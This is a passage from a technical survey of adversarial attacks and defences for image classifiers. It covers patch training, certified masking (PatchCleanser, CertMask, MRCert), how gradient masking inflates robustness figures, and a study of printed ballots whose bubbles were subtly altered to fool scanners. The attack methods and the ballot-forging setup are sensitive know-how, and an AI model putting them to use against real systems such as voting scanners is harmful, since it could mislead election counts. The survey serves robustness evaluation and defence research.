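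The reply is that a trade-off can exist even if current networks have not reached it. Extra images also improve ordinary training, so the gap between ordinarily and adversarially trained networks may persist while both improve. Of the 184 leaderboard models that Bunzel could match with an ordinary architecture, very few had higher clean accuracy than their counterparts, and by at most 0.40 points.

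For CIFAR-10, the evidence suggests that a shortage of data causes most of the drop in accuracy, and that a smaller part is unavoidable at 8/255 because some attacked images really do change class. CIFAR-100 is harder to judge. It has only a tenth as many real training images per class, which would explain a larger drop, but its classes are also more alike, so a change within the budget may more often turn one into another. The most direct test would be to train an ordinary and a robust network on the same hundreds of millions of generated images, but nobody has yet published that comparison for both datasets.

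## Adversarial training against patches

Training a classifier against noise does not reliably protect it against patches. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested this on two small tasks, recognising ten people from photographs of their faces and telling apart 16 kinds of US road sign. They trained networks against PGD noise, starting at a budget of 4/255 and doubling it in stages to 16/255. On faces, this worked well against noise. Under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, the trained network had an accuracy of 73.6%, while an undefended one had 0%.

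They then attacked the same kinds of network with universal patches at random positions and angles. The table shows accuracy by patch size.

| Patch, share of image | Faces, undefended | Faces, noise-trained | Road signs, undefended | Road signs, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 94.2% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| 5% | 80.7% | 48.3% | 75.9% | 86.9% |
| 10% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 58.6% | 70.2% |
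| 15% | 19.4% | 28.9% | 40.7% | 66.1% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 23.5% | 33.1% | 51.1% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 19.0% | 22.5% | 40.8% |

On road signs, noise training raised accuracy by 11 to 25 points. On faces, it made the network more vulnerable to patches covering 5% or 10% of the image. It helped only against larger patches, where accuracy was already low.

Two other attacks gave similar results. Against patterned eyeglass frames covering 6.5% of a face image, the best noise-trained networks kept less than 40% accuracy under strong attacks, and their accuracy on unaltered images was below 70%. Against stickers on stop signs, the undefended network had 25% accuracy after 1,000 attack steps, and the best noise-trained network had 42.5%.

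Wu and colleagues suggested that noise training might protect poorly against patches because noise attacks are too hard for a network to learn from, or because they are too unlike patches. The networks' good results against noise favour the second explanation. Noise training teaches a network to tolerate small shifts in every pixel, but never exposes it to a region whose pixels have all changed completely. Noise-trained networks did resist Pintor and colleagues' ready-made patches better than ordinary networks, but that was only a transfer attack.

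### Adding location to the inner problem

A defender can instead train on patches. The min-max objective stays the same, except that the attacker now chooses the region r and its contents p:

min over θ of E[ max over r, p of L(θ, r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ p, y) + L(θ, x, y) ]

As before, r is 0 inside the patch and 1 elsewhere. The last term is the loss on the clean image, which keeps the network accurate when there is no patch.

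An attacker can use the gradient to change a patch's contents but not to choose its position, because a patch moves in whole pixels. A square 32 pixels wide fits into a 224 by 224 image in 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions, and the best contents depend on the position. Sharma and colleagues therefore call conventional adversarial training infeasible for patches. The methods below make it feasible by searching only some of the positions or by generating patches with less computation.

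### Moving the patch during training

Rao and colleagues trained small ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs in 43 classes. They made the training patches with the location search from the section on making patches, which shifts the patch two pixels at a time while PGD changes its contents. Half of each training batch was clean, and the other half had 8-by-8-pixel patches optimised for 25 steps.

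As in the attacks on undefended networks, the test used 33 starting points per image, three with 1,000 steps and the rest with 100. The figures below are for attacks that searched in all four directions.

| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Signs, clean | Signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 1.2% |
| Random contents, random location | 90.9% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 20.1% |
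| Optimised contents, fixed location | 89.9% | 14.9% | 97.9% | 6.1% |
| Optimised contents, random location | 90.9% | 36.7% | 97.9% | 83.6% |
| Optimised contents, search in one random direction per step | 91.3% | 37.2% | 97.6% | 89.6% |
| Optimised contents, search in all four directions | 91.2% | 54.9% | 97.3% | 89.4% |

Training with the patch in one corner gave little protection against patches placed elsewhere. On traffic signs, it was less effective than training on random patterns in random places.

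The full search appears clearly best on CIFAR-10, but it used more computation because it needs four extra forward passes at every step. Rao and colleagues repeated the comparison with 50 forward passes per attack for each method. Random placement then had 50 steps and reached 64.3%, while the full search had only 10 and reached 43.5%. The 64.3% is also higher than anything in the table, so on CIFAR-10 extra steps optimising the patch's contents seem to help more than a search for its location. On traffic signs, the one-direction search was still the best, at 89.6%.

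Unlike noise training, patch training did not lower clean accuracy in these experiments. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images differ so much from clean ones that learning to classify them doesn't affect the rest of the network's behaviour. Sharma and colleagues expect patch training to lower clean accuracy because it shifts the decision boundary. Other teams' results, described below, are mixed.

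The robust accuracies are probably too high. With 50 attack steps and three starting points, the network trained with the full search appeared to have a robust accuracy of 75.6%, about 21 points more than in the full test. For the network trained with random placement, accuracy under a random-location attack fell from 81.9% at 100 steps to 62.1% at 500 and 42.8% at 1,000. It was still falling steeply when the test ended, so a longer attack would probably have caused more misclassifications. The patches were also kept out of the centre of the image in both training and testing.

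### Placing a rectangle first

Wu and colleagues separate the choice of location from the choice of contents. For each training image, their attack works as follows.

1. Slide a plain grey rectangle across the image, in steps of 5 pixels for faces and 2 for road signs, and record the loss at each position.
2. Keep the position with the highest loss.
3. Run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle.

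Sliding the rectangle takes up to about 2,000 forward passes for a face image. A faster version computes the gradient for the original image once and sums its squared values inside each possible rectangle. It then tries the grey rectangle only at the positions with the highest totals, the top 30 for faces and the top 10 for signs.

On faces, they trained with rectangles covering 10% of the image. The table shows accuracy under the universal patch attack for two shapes, both placed by the exhaustive search.

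| Patch in the test | Trained on 100 × 50 rectangles | Trained on 70 × 70 squares |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 5% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| 10% | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| 15% | 97.2% | 96.5% |
| 20% | 81.2% | 63.2% |
| 25% | 24.2% | 44.1% |

Protection extends somewhat beyond the patch size used in training and then falls sharply. The accuracy of the network trained on rectangles dropped by 73 points as patches grew from 15% to 25% of the image. The decline was gentler on road signs, where the rectangles in training covered about 5% of the image. The best network's accuracy fell from 88.4% under patches of 10% to 58.7% under patches of 25%. Its accuracy on clean images was 94.7%, almost 4 points lower than the undefended network's, so training on patches can reduce clean accuracy.

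Training on one rectangle also helped against other shapes and against several patches at once. The networks resisted the eyeglass frames much better than noise-trained ones did. The stop-sign attack uses a set of small rectangles, and after 1,000 steps of it the best network was still 90.5% accurate. That figure is uncertain because the test had only 40 stop signs and the result depended heavily on the training settings. Networks trained with 20, 30 and 50 PGD steps scored 79%, 90.5% and 88.5% respectively. All three did far better than the noise-trained network, which scored 42.5%.

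More seriously, none of the tests searched for the location where a patch would do the most harm. The eyeglass frames and stickers had fixed positions, and the universal patches were placed at random. Rao and colleagues also point out that universal patches are weaker than patches made for a single image. The 97% on faces and their own 54.9% on CIFAR-10 therefore come from tests of very different strength.

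### A network that supplies the patches

Optimising a universal patch can take several minutes, which is too slow to repeat for every training batch. *Vax-a-Net* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2020) trains a second network, the generator, which produces patches in less than a second. The generator receives random numbers and a target class, and outputs a patch of 64 by 64 pixels. The training program crops the patch to a circle, rotates it by up to 45 degrees, scales it to between 1% and 25% of the image and pastes it anywhere.

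The generator first trains against a frozen classifier until about 80% of its patches succeed. The two networks then train alternately, the generator to fool the current classifier and the classifier to label the patched images correctly. The classifier's loss also includes clean images and, with double weight, real images of the target classes. Without these images, the classifier could learn to resist a "toaster" patch by never predicting "toaster".

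Gittings and colleagues applied this to three ImageNet classifiers. Training took 2 to 3 hours on one graphics processor, and the classifiers run as fast as before. Gittings and colleagues tested the classifiers on 50,000 images with patches made by Brown and colleagues' method.

| Test | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, undefended | 69.2% | 77.0% | 78.8% |
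| Clean, defended | 72.5% | 77.2% | 80.3% |
| 10% patch, undefended | 4.1% | 6.8% | 9.3% |
| 10% patch, defended | 41.0% | 51.3% | 60.7% |
| 25% patch, defended | 14.7% | 23.5% | 35.0% |
| 10% patch made on the undefended network, defended | 64.2% | 68.4% | 75.0% |

Clean accuracy did not fall. The defence gave substantial but partial protection against patches of 10% and weak protection against patches of 25%, although training had included patches of that size. The last row shows a transfer attack, against which the defence looked 14 to 23 points better than it did against patches computed on the defended network.

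Even the white-box results may overstate how well the defence works. The attacker placed patches at random without searching for a better position, and the test used the same ten target classes as the generator's training. In a physical test, Gittings and colleagues took 126 photographs of a printed patch designed to make VGG answer "potpie". The undefended network answered "potpie" 84 times and gave the correct label 9 times. The defended network answered "potpie" 5 times, gave the correct label 71 times, and gave some other wrong label 50 times.

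### Noise and patches together

A real attacker might use noise and patches, but the three teams trained their patch-resistant networks only on patches and clean images. Their results therefore don't show how much robustness a network would lose against each attack if it were trained on both. The face experiment suggests that the two kinds of robustness can conflict, since noise training lowered accuracy under 5% patches from 80.7% to 48.3%. A defender could include both attacks in the loss, which means computing both for every batch, or train the network against noise and handle patches with a defence that covers parts of the image.

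### Covering the patch instead

PatchCleanser, the certified defence by Xiang and colleagues, puts masks over the image to hide the patch from the classifier. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the masks must be large and numerous enough that at least one covers it completely. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide.

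For a 224 by 224 image and a patch 32 pixels wide, six mask positions along each side are enough if the masks are 64 pixels wide and at most 33 pixels apart. This gives 36 masks, each covering about 8% of the image. Three positions along each side would give only 9 masks, but each would have to be 96 pixels wide and cover 18% of the image, which would make the object harder to recognise.

At least one of the 36 masked images contains none of the attacker's pixels. But the attacker may control the classifier's predictions on all the others, so a majority vote could pick the wrong label. PatchCleanser resolves this with a second round of masks.

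1. Classify the image under each mask separately. If all the answers agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, find the most common label. Take each mask that gave a different label, keep it in place, and add every mask from the set in turn as a second mask.
3. If all the answers under one of these first masks agree, return that label.
4. If no first mask passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

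Suppose the image shows a dog, and 33 masks give "cat", two give "fox" and one gives "dog". If a "fox" mask leaves part of the patch visible, one of the second masks will cover the patch and change the answer to "dog". The procedure rejects "fox" because the answers disagree. The "dog" mask already covers the patch, so adding a second mask should make no difference, and the procedure returns "dog".

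The proof's one condition is that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including two masks in the same place. If this holds, the procedure cannot return a wrong label at any of its three exits.

- It can't return a wrong label in step 1, because at least one mask covers the patch. The image under that mask is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the classifier gives the correct label and the answers can't all be wrong.
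- A wrong label can't pass step 3, because one of the second masks covers the patch and produces the correct label.
- The procedure can't reach step 4 with a wrong majority, because the mask that covers the patch would then be in the minority. All its answers in the second round are correct, so step 3 would already have returned the correct label.

The tester can check the condition on the clean image without running any attack. With 36 masks there are 666 different pairs to check, counting each mask paired with itself. If the classifier is right on all of them, no patch of the stated size can change the result, whatever its contents.

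The 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet is the share of test images that pass this check against a 2% patch. The clean accuracy of 83.9% is less than one percentage point below the same vision transformer's accuracy without the defence. The classifier needs to cope with missing regions. According to *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), PatchCleanser fine-tunes it for this with Cutout, which blanks out parts of the training images.

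Certified masking has a major advantage over adversarial training, since a better attack cannot reduce its certified accuracy of 62.1%, while the robust accuracies of some patch-trained networks were still falling when the tests ended. But the patch sizes differ too much for a direct comparison, as Gittings and colleagues tested patches of 10% and 25%, which would need much larger masks. Masking is also slower, because a patch-trained network classifies each image once, while PatchCleanser with 36 masks needs 36 predictions when they all agree and up to 1,296 when they don't. *PatchCURE* (2023) generalises the method by also allowing masks on a network's internal feature maps, so that the earlier layers need to run only once.

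### What the proof assumes

The certificate covers one square patch, anywhere in the image, that is no larger than the defender's estimate. In the example above, a patch 40 pixels wide can stick out from under every mask. The defender therefore has to overestimate the size, which requires larger masks and lowers accuracy. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who adds faint noise to the rest of the image.

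Xiang and colleagues note that the method can be adapted to other shapes and to several patches, provided the mask set covers them. But the computation increases quickly with the number of patches. To cover two patches, each "mask" has to be a pair of squares, so the check has to consider up to four squares at once. With the same 36 positions, that is about 67,000 combinations per image instead of 666, and four squares can hide almost a third of the image.

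### Certified masking in 2025 and 2026

PatchCleanser remained the main point of comparison in 2025. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends double masking to classifiers that assign several labels to one image, calls it the state of the art for single-label classifiers. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim to improve on PatchCleanser with only one round of masks. They arrange the masks so that every possible patch lies completely inside at least k of them, usually with k = 6. If the answers disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the system returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the most common one.

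The table shows the accuracies they report for the same vision transformer on ImageNet.

| Patch, share of image | PatchCleanser, clean | PatchCleanser, certified | CertMask, clean | CertMask, certified (claimed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% | 84.1% | 77.6% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% | 84.5% | 74.0% |

There is good reason to doubt that these certificates are as strong as PatchCleanser's. The paper's four theorems concern how many masks it takes to cover every patch k times, and do not show that the vote then returns the correct label. Suppose there are 12 masks and k is 2. Two masks cover the patch and give the correct answer, "dog", while the attacker influences the other ten. If those ten give one "dog", two "cat" and seven "fox", then "cat" is the only label that appears exactly twice, and the rule returns it. An attacker may find this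 pattern hard to produce, but a proof has to rule it out. PatchCleanser's second round is meant to solve this problem.

Certified accuracy falls as the masks get larger, reaching 62% at a mask width of 120 pixels. Oddly, the paper gives a higher figure, 66.8%, for patches 130 pixels wide, which need even larger masks.

A single round is not necessarily faster either. Lyu and colleagues emphasise that CertMask's computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. But CertMask uses many more masks. For a 2% patch, with masks 48 pixels wide and k = 6, their formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 predictions for every image, close to the worst case of PatchCleanser with 36 masks. CertMask also assumes a single rectangular patch of known size.

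*MRCert* (2026) addresses a different limitation. The operator of a deployed system has no clean, labelled image to check, and the photograph may already contain a patch. The paper builds on a certificate that Yatsura and colleagues proposed in 2023, which holds if the system would give the same label to every image that differs from the photograph by one patch. The original, unpatched scene is one of those images, so when the certificate holds, the system gives the photograph the same label as it would have given the original, although that label may be wrong.

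PatchCleanser's own check is of little use here. A successful patch makes the classifier's answer depend on whether a mask covers the patch, so the check fails on the images the operator is worried about. According to *MRCert*, earlier defences either cannot certify such images or are less accurate on clean ones.

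## What gradient masking is and how to recognise it

Gradient masking is a fault in the gradients that attacks such as PGD follow. Papernot and colleagues described it in 2017 as a lack of useful gradients for generating adversarial examples, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner adopt that definition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). The gradient may be zero, point in an unhelpful direction, or change at random each time the attacker computes it. PGD then finds few adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy is too high. Gradient masking is unrelated to the masks that PatchCleanser uses to hide pixels from a classifier.

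Athalye and colleagues also introduced a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for defences whose design inevitably masks the gradient, for example by including a step with no derivative. Gradient masking also covers networks whose gradients become misleading during training, as in the catastrophic overfitting described earlier.

### A failed search does not prove robustness

PGD can fail even when an adversarial example exists within the budget, so its failure does not prove that there are none. Whether an adversarial example exists depends only on the labels the classifier gives to the images within the budget, and gradients have no effect on those labels. If a defender altered the network's software to report every gradient as zero, PGD would make no progress, but the classifier would give the same labels as before and every adversarial example would still work.

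Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe gradient masking as breaking the attacker's optimiser while leaving the class boundaries largely unchanged. Such defences are therefore highly vulnerable to transfer attacks from a substitute network that has usable gradients and similar class boundaries.

A network with masked gradients may still be robust, so a tester who finds masking has learned only that the attack was too weak to show whether the network is robust.

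### An example with eight brightness levels

One simple defence reduces the precision of the pixel values before they reach the network. Kurakin and colleagues include it among the preprocessing defences that fail when the attacker knows about them.

Suppose the defender rounds each value to the nearest of eight levels: 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. The thresholds are halfway between neighbouring levels, at 0.071, 0.214, 0.357 and so on. Both 0.30 and 0.301 round to 0.286, so a tiny change makes no difference to what the network receives, and the slope is zero. The same is true of every value that is not exactly on a threshold, so the whole gradient is zero and PGD stays at its starting point.

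Adding noise of 8/255, or 0.031, raises a value of 0.30 to 0.331, which still rounds to 0.286. But a value of 0.34 rises to 0.371, passes the threshold at 0.357 and rounds to 0.429. If the pixel values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, about 22% of them (7 × 0.031) are close enough to a threshold to cross it. Each of these changes by a full step of 0.143, so the average change is 0.22 × 0.143 ≈ 0.031, the same as without rounding.

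Rounding hides the gradient but does not weaken the attack on the earlier simplified classifier, which multiplied each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. Without rounding, computed noise of 8/255 shifted the score by 0.96. With rounding, about 675 values move by 0.143 each, which again shifts the score by about 0.96. The attacker only needs to know which values to raise and which to lower, and can get this from the gradient of the same classifier without the rounding step.

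This average depends on the image. A black pixel is 0.071 below the nearest threshold, so noise of 8/255 can't change it after rounding. On pictures that are almost entirely black and white, such as MNIST digits, rounding therefore removes noise this faint. It doesn't help much at the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, because the attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.3, which rounds to 0.286.

### How gradients become useless

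Rounding is one of several steps without a useful derivative. Another is a hard threshold, which some defenders have used in place of a smooth activation function to mask gradients. Athalye and colleagues call the result shattered gradients. The term also covers cases where every step has a derivative but following it does not lead to a high loss, or where numerical errors corrupt the gradient.

Randomness is another cause. Some defences add noise to the image or the network, or transform the image randomly, so the attacker measures a different slope each time. Suppose raising one pixel value raises the average loss at a rate of 0.1, but the measured slopes are normally distributed around that figure with a standard deviation of 1. A single measurement then has the correct sign only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. The average of 100 measurements has the correct sign 84% of the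 time.

Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence runs an image through a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input. To compute the gradient, the software multiplies together the slopes of all the repetitions. With 32-bit numbers, a gradient of 1 rounds to zero after 150 repetitions if each one halves it, and becomes too large to represent after 128 if each one doubles it.

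Finally, the network's output can saturate. The cross-entropy gradient becomes zero when the network is so confident that the wrong classes' probabilities round to zero, as described in the section on noise.

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, is the best-known early defence with this effect. The defender trains a network that divides its scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. A second network then learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. The defender sets the temperature back to 1 when deploying the second network.

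With two classes and a temperature of 100, giving the correct class a probability of 99% during training requires its score to be 4.6 higher than the other after the division, and therefore 460 higher before it. At a temperature of 1, the difference stays at 460 and the wrong class gets a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The temperature does not affect which score is highest, so the labels stay the same. Carlini and Wagner broke the defence with their margin loss, which does not use the probabilities.

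### A module that masks on purpose

Most defenders who masked gradients did not set out to do so, or at least did not say so. Pei, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Concealment*, made it their stated aim. Their Gradient Concealment Module needs no training and replaces each value x with

x + a · sin(wx)

where a is 10⁻⁸ and w is 10²⁰. The sine term changes x by at most 10⁻⁸, but its slope, a · w · cos(wx), can be as large as 10¹². It overwhelms the real gradient. Its sign flips whenever x changes by about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, while neighbouring 32-bit numbers just above 0.5 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the sign the attacker sees is effectively arbitrary.

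Pei and colleagues tested the module on ImageNet against the FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks. The table shows the accuracy of two of their networks under attack, counting only the images that each network classified correctly without an attack.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with module | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 with module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 31.8% | 95.2% | 15.9% | 92.2% |
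| PGD, 8/255 | 0.0% | 97.4% | 0.0% | 98.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 budget of 8 | 0.2% | 95.1% | 0.9% | 93.3% |

The gain they advertise, 63.41 percentage points, is for ResNet-50 under FGSM. Clean accuracy barely changed.

All three attacks compute their gradients through the module, so the figures only show that the module disrupts those gradients. An attacker can compute gradients on the network without the module instead. The module changes each value by less than a hundred-thousandth of one brightness step (1/255), so the networks with and without it should give the same label to nearly every image. PGD at 8/255 fooled the plain ResNet-50 on essentially every image it had classified correctly. The same altered images should fool the network with the module almost as often, which would put its true robust accuracy near zero. Pei and colleagues do not report testing the network with the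 module on these images.

### Five warning signs

A tester can suspect masking without knowing how the defence works. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if the attacks are working properly.

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. An iterative attack can correct its course after each step, so it should do at least as well. If it doesn't, it has probably got stuck at a point where no small move raises the loss.
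- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and could run the same attack.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the picture with one of a different class, so every classifier should have a robust accuracy of zero.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Random noise is much less effective than computed noise, so even 100,000 random tries should not beat a working gradient attack.
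- A much larger budget does not make the attack much more successful. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255.

The results for the Gradient Concealment Module show two of these signs. FGSM did more damage than PGD to both networks in the table. The attack budget also made almost no difference to accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of one adversarially trained network under PGD fell from 85.9% at 2/255 to 55.2% at 10/255 without the module, but stayed between 90.2% and 90.5% with it.

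The size of the gap between gradient-free and gradient attacks indicates how badly the gradient attacks failed. In Croce and Hein's tests, the gradient-free Square Attack beat the best gradient attack on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network by only two points, which suggests that the gradient attacks missed adversarial examples for a few images. On the Pang network, Square Attack beat APGD with cross-entropy by more than 50 points, which shows that APGD with cross-entropy had clearly failed there.

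### Masking that passes all five checks

Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs might not cover every case. Later researchers nevertheless used them as a checklist and claimed that a defence with none of the signs did not get its robustness from masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give the defence Parametric Noise Injection as a counterexample. It adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values, and the network learns during adversarial training how much noise to add.

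They trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and DeiT-S, a transformer, on all 1,000, each with and without the noise at a budget of 4/255. They then attacked the networks with 10 steps of PGD, first using one gradient per step, then averaging the gradient over 25 random draws for ResNet-50 and 5 for DeiT-S.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, one gradient | PGD, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
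| ResNet-50 | 78.1% | 50.9% | no randomness to average |
| ResNet-50 with noise in the weights | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S | 65.0% | 27.2% | no randomness to average |
| DeiT-S with noise in the weights | 68.8% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

The noise seemed to make ResNet-50 almost 10 points more robust. Once the attacker averaged the gradients, the network turned out to be 6 points less robust than the one without noise. The 44.5% that remained probably came from adversarial training.

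The claim that this defence shows none of the five signs comes from the paper that introduced it, and Popovic and colleagues do not report repeating the checks. Their figures agree with the claim on one point, since the iterative attack was still stronger than the single-step one. With a single gradient per step, PGD left the noisy ResNet-50 with 60.6% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for FGSM. Moderate noise probably makes each gradient less accurate but still useful, so all gradient attacks lose some strength while their order stays normal and larger budgets still help. The five signs are good at exposing severe masking but can miss partial masking.

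Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checklist, but accept that it may still miss some cases. A sign of gradient masking in a paper on a defence is strong evidence that the attack used to test the defence was weak, but finding no signs is very little evidence that the attack was strong.

### Plotting the loss

Gradient masking is sometimes visible in a plot of the loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) plots the loss for a defence that gives a network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. The defence also reads class scores from several internal layers and combines them with a special rule.

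They started from an image and chose two perpendicular directions, one towards a known adversarial example and the other random. They then measured the loss on a grid of images reached by moving different distances along each. The loss surface was covered in spikes, so an attacker following the local slope would soon get stuck. When they held the random noise constant, the surface became much smoother, although one significant dip remained. Averaging the loss over many runs also smoothed the overall shape but left small spikes.

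The comparison shows that the spikes come mainly from randomness, so averaging may remedy them. A plot alone can't rule out gradient masking, since it shows only two directions out of thousands. Drawing this plot also requires an adversarial example, which a tester won't yet have if every attack has failed.

The defence's inventors had used a different visual argument for its robustness. When an attacker alters a blank image without limit to make the defended network classify it as a cat, the image develops cat-like features, as it does with many robust networks. Zhang and colleagues showed that this sign is unreliable. On 100 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, the defence had a robust accuracy of 62% under AutoAttack but 11% under attacks adapted to it.

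### A unit test for the attack

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues test the attack instead of the defence. For each test image, they modify the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it.

1. Draw random images well inside the budget around the original, and others exactly on its edge.
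2. Run them all through the defended network, stopping before the last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to sort the results into two classes, "inner" and "edge". Skip this test image if the new layer makes any mistakes.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the old one's, which preserves any problem with saturated outputs.
5. Run the attack from the original image and record whether it reaches an image that the new classifier labels "edge".

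The original image is in the "inner" class, so every edge image from the first step is an adversarial example within the budget. If the attack finds none, the attack is at fault. The tester also tries random search, with about as many images as the attack uses. If random search succeeds just as often, the test was too easy to show whether the attack works.

If a defence also has a detector that rejects suspicious images, the test uses only edge images that the detector accepts. An attack could pass this test while ignoring the detector, so Zimmermann and colleagues require an adequate attack to also pass an inverted test, in which it has to find images the detector rejects.

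Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, all against L-infinity noise. For 11 of them, the attack in the original paper failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of these 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. The stronger attacks that broke the defences passed the test. Zhang and colleagues ran the test on the attack originally used to evaluate the multi-resolution defence, and it found the planted example only 60% of the time.

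A failed test does not prove that the defence is weak. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a failure to an error in a mathematical proof, which leaves the theorem unproved but possibly true. Passing is not conclusive either, because the test replaces the last layer. If a defence has an unusual feature in its final step, the tester has to build a version of the test that keeps that feature.

### Ballot scanners that masked by accident

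Gradients can fail even when nobody has tried to defend the network. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found this in classifiers for US ballots. A ballot scanner decides whether a voter has filled in the bubble, the small oval next to a candidate's name. The attacker in the study controls a company that prints ballots, and adds faint noise to a bubble so that it looks empty but the scanner reads it as filled.

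The team trained six common types of classifier, without any defence, on images of 40 by 50 pixels. They were a linear support vector machine, three convolutional networks (a small one with three convolutional layers, VGG-16 and ResNet-20) and two transformers, CaiT and Twins. As far as the team knows, none is used in a real voting machine. One training set had 42,679 images of clearly blank or filled bubbles, and the other added 423,703 artificial marks that were hard to classify.

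They then ran 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031 and checked whether every value in the gradient was zero. For the ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles, the first gradient was zero for all 500 filled and all 500 blank bubbles tested. For the small convolutional network, it was zero for all 500 filled bubbles but none of the blank ones. It was never zero for the support vector machine on these images.

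The cause was saturation. For one filled mark, ResNet-20 gave the two classes scores of 49.2 and −48.6. The wrong class's probability should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but 32-bit numbers lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸, and the software returned zero. A similar-looking mark had scores of 18.5 and −18.1, which gave the wrong class a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, large enough for a usable gradient. Mahmood and colleagues note that graphics processors often use a less precise number format by default, which can make the problem more common. A random start does not reliably solve the problem, because the gradient can still be zero after the first step.

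They solved it by changing the loss. The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so they kept only its numerator, which is the margin loss. Its slope with respect to each score is always 1 or −1, however confident the network is. The table shows accuracy under APGD with each loss. A budget of 255/255 is no limit, because the attacker can turn any bubble image into any other image.

| Classifier | Training images | Loss | 8/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
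|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | | Margin | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | Clear and ambiguous | Cross-entropy | 30.4% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | | Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small convolutional network | Clear and ambiguous | Cross-entropy | 82.5% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| | | Margin | 82.4% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | Clear and ambiguous | Cross-entropy | 100% | 0% | 45.3% |
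| | | Margin | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Twins | Clear and ambiguous | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | | Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With cross-entropy, the attack failed on many images even without a limit, and larger budgets sometimes made it less successful. A third warning sign was that, without a limit, FGSM reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles to 0%, while PGD left it at 100%. Only the convolutional networks showed these signs. The accuracy of the support vector machine and the two transformers fell to 0% with either loss when there was no limit.

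Masking and robustness can also occur together. The ResNet-20 trained only on clear bubbles withstood attacks using both losses at 8/255, so it may well be robust at that budget despite its zero gradients. The version also trained on ambiguous marks seemed somewhat robust but was not. A real scanner would need training on ambiguous marks, since the classifiers trained only on clear bubbles were less than 80% accurate when the test included such marks.

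### The printed ballots

Mahmood and colleagues then printed the attacked bubbles on an office laser printer and scanned them. The printer imitates grey with patterns of black dots, which lowered the classifiers' accuracy even on clean bubbles to below 90%, so the team trained a separate network to clean up the scans. They made the noise with the margin loss, using the classifiers trained on both kinds of image, and judged noise of up to 16/255 unnoticeable on paper. The table shows the share of 500 blank bubbles that each classifier still read as blank.

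| Classifier | Printed, no attack | 16/255, before printing | 8/255, printed | 16/255, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 84.8% | 0% | 22.6% | 0% |
| CaiT | 100% | 0% | 97.4% | 13.6% |
| Twins | 100% | 0% | 84.2% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20 | 99.4% | 0% | 98.4% | 96.2% |
| Small convolutional network | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Printing removed most of the attack's effect on four of the six classifiers. The attack did not account for the printer or the clean-up network, and one that did might keep more of its effect.

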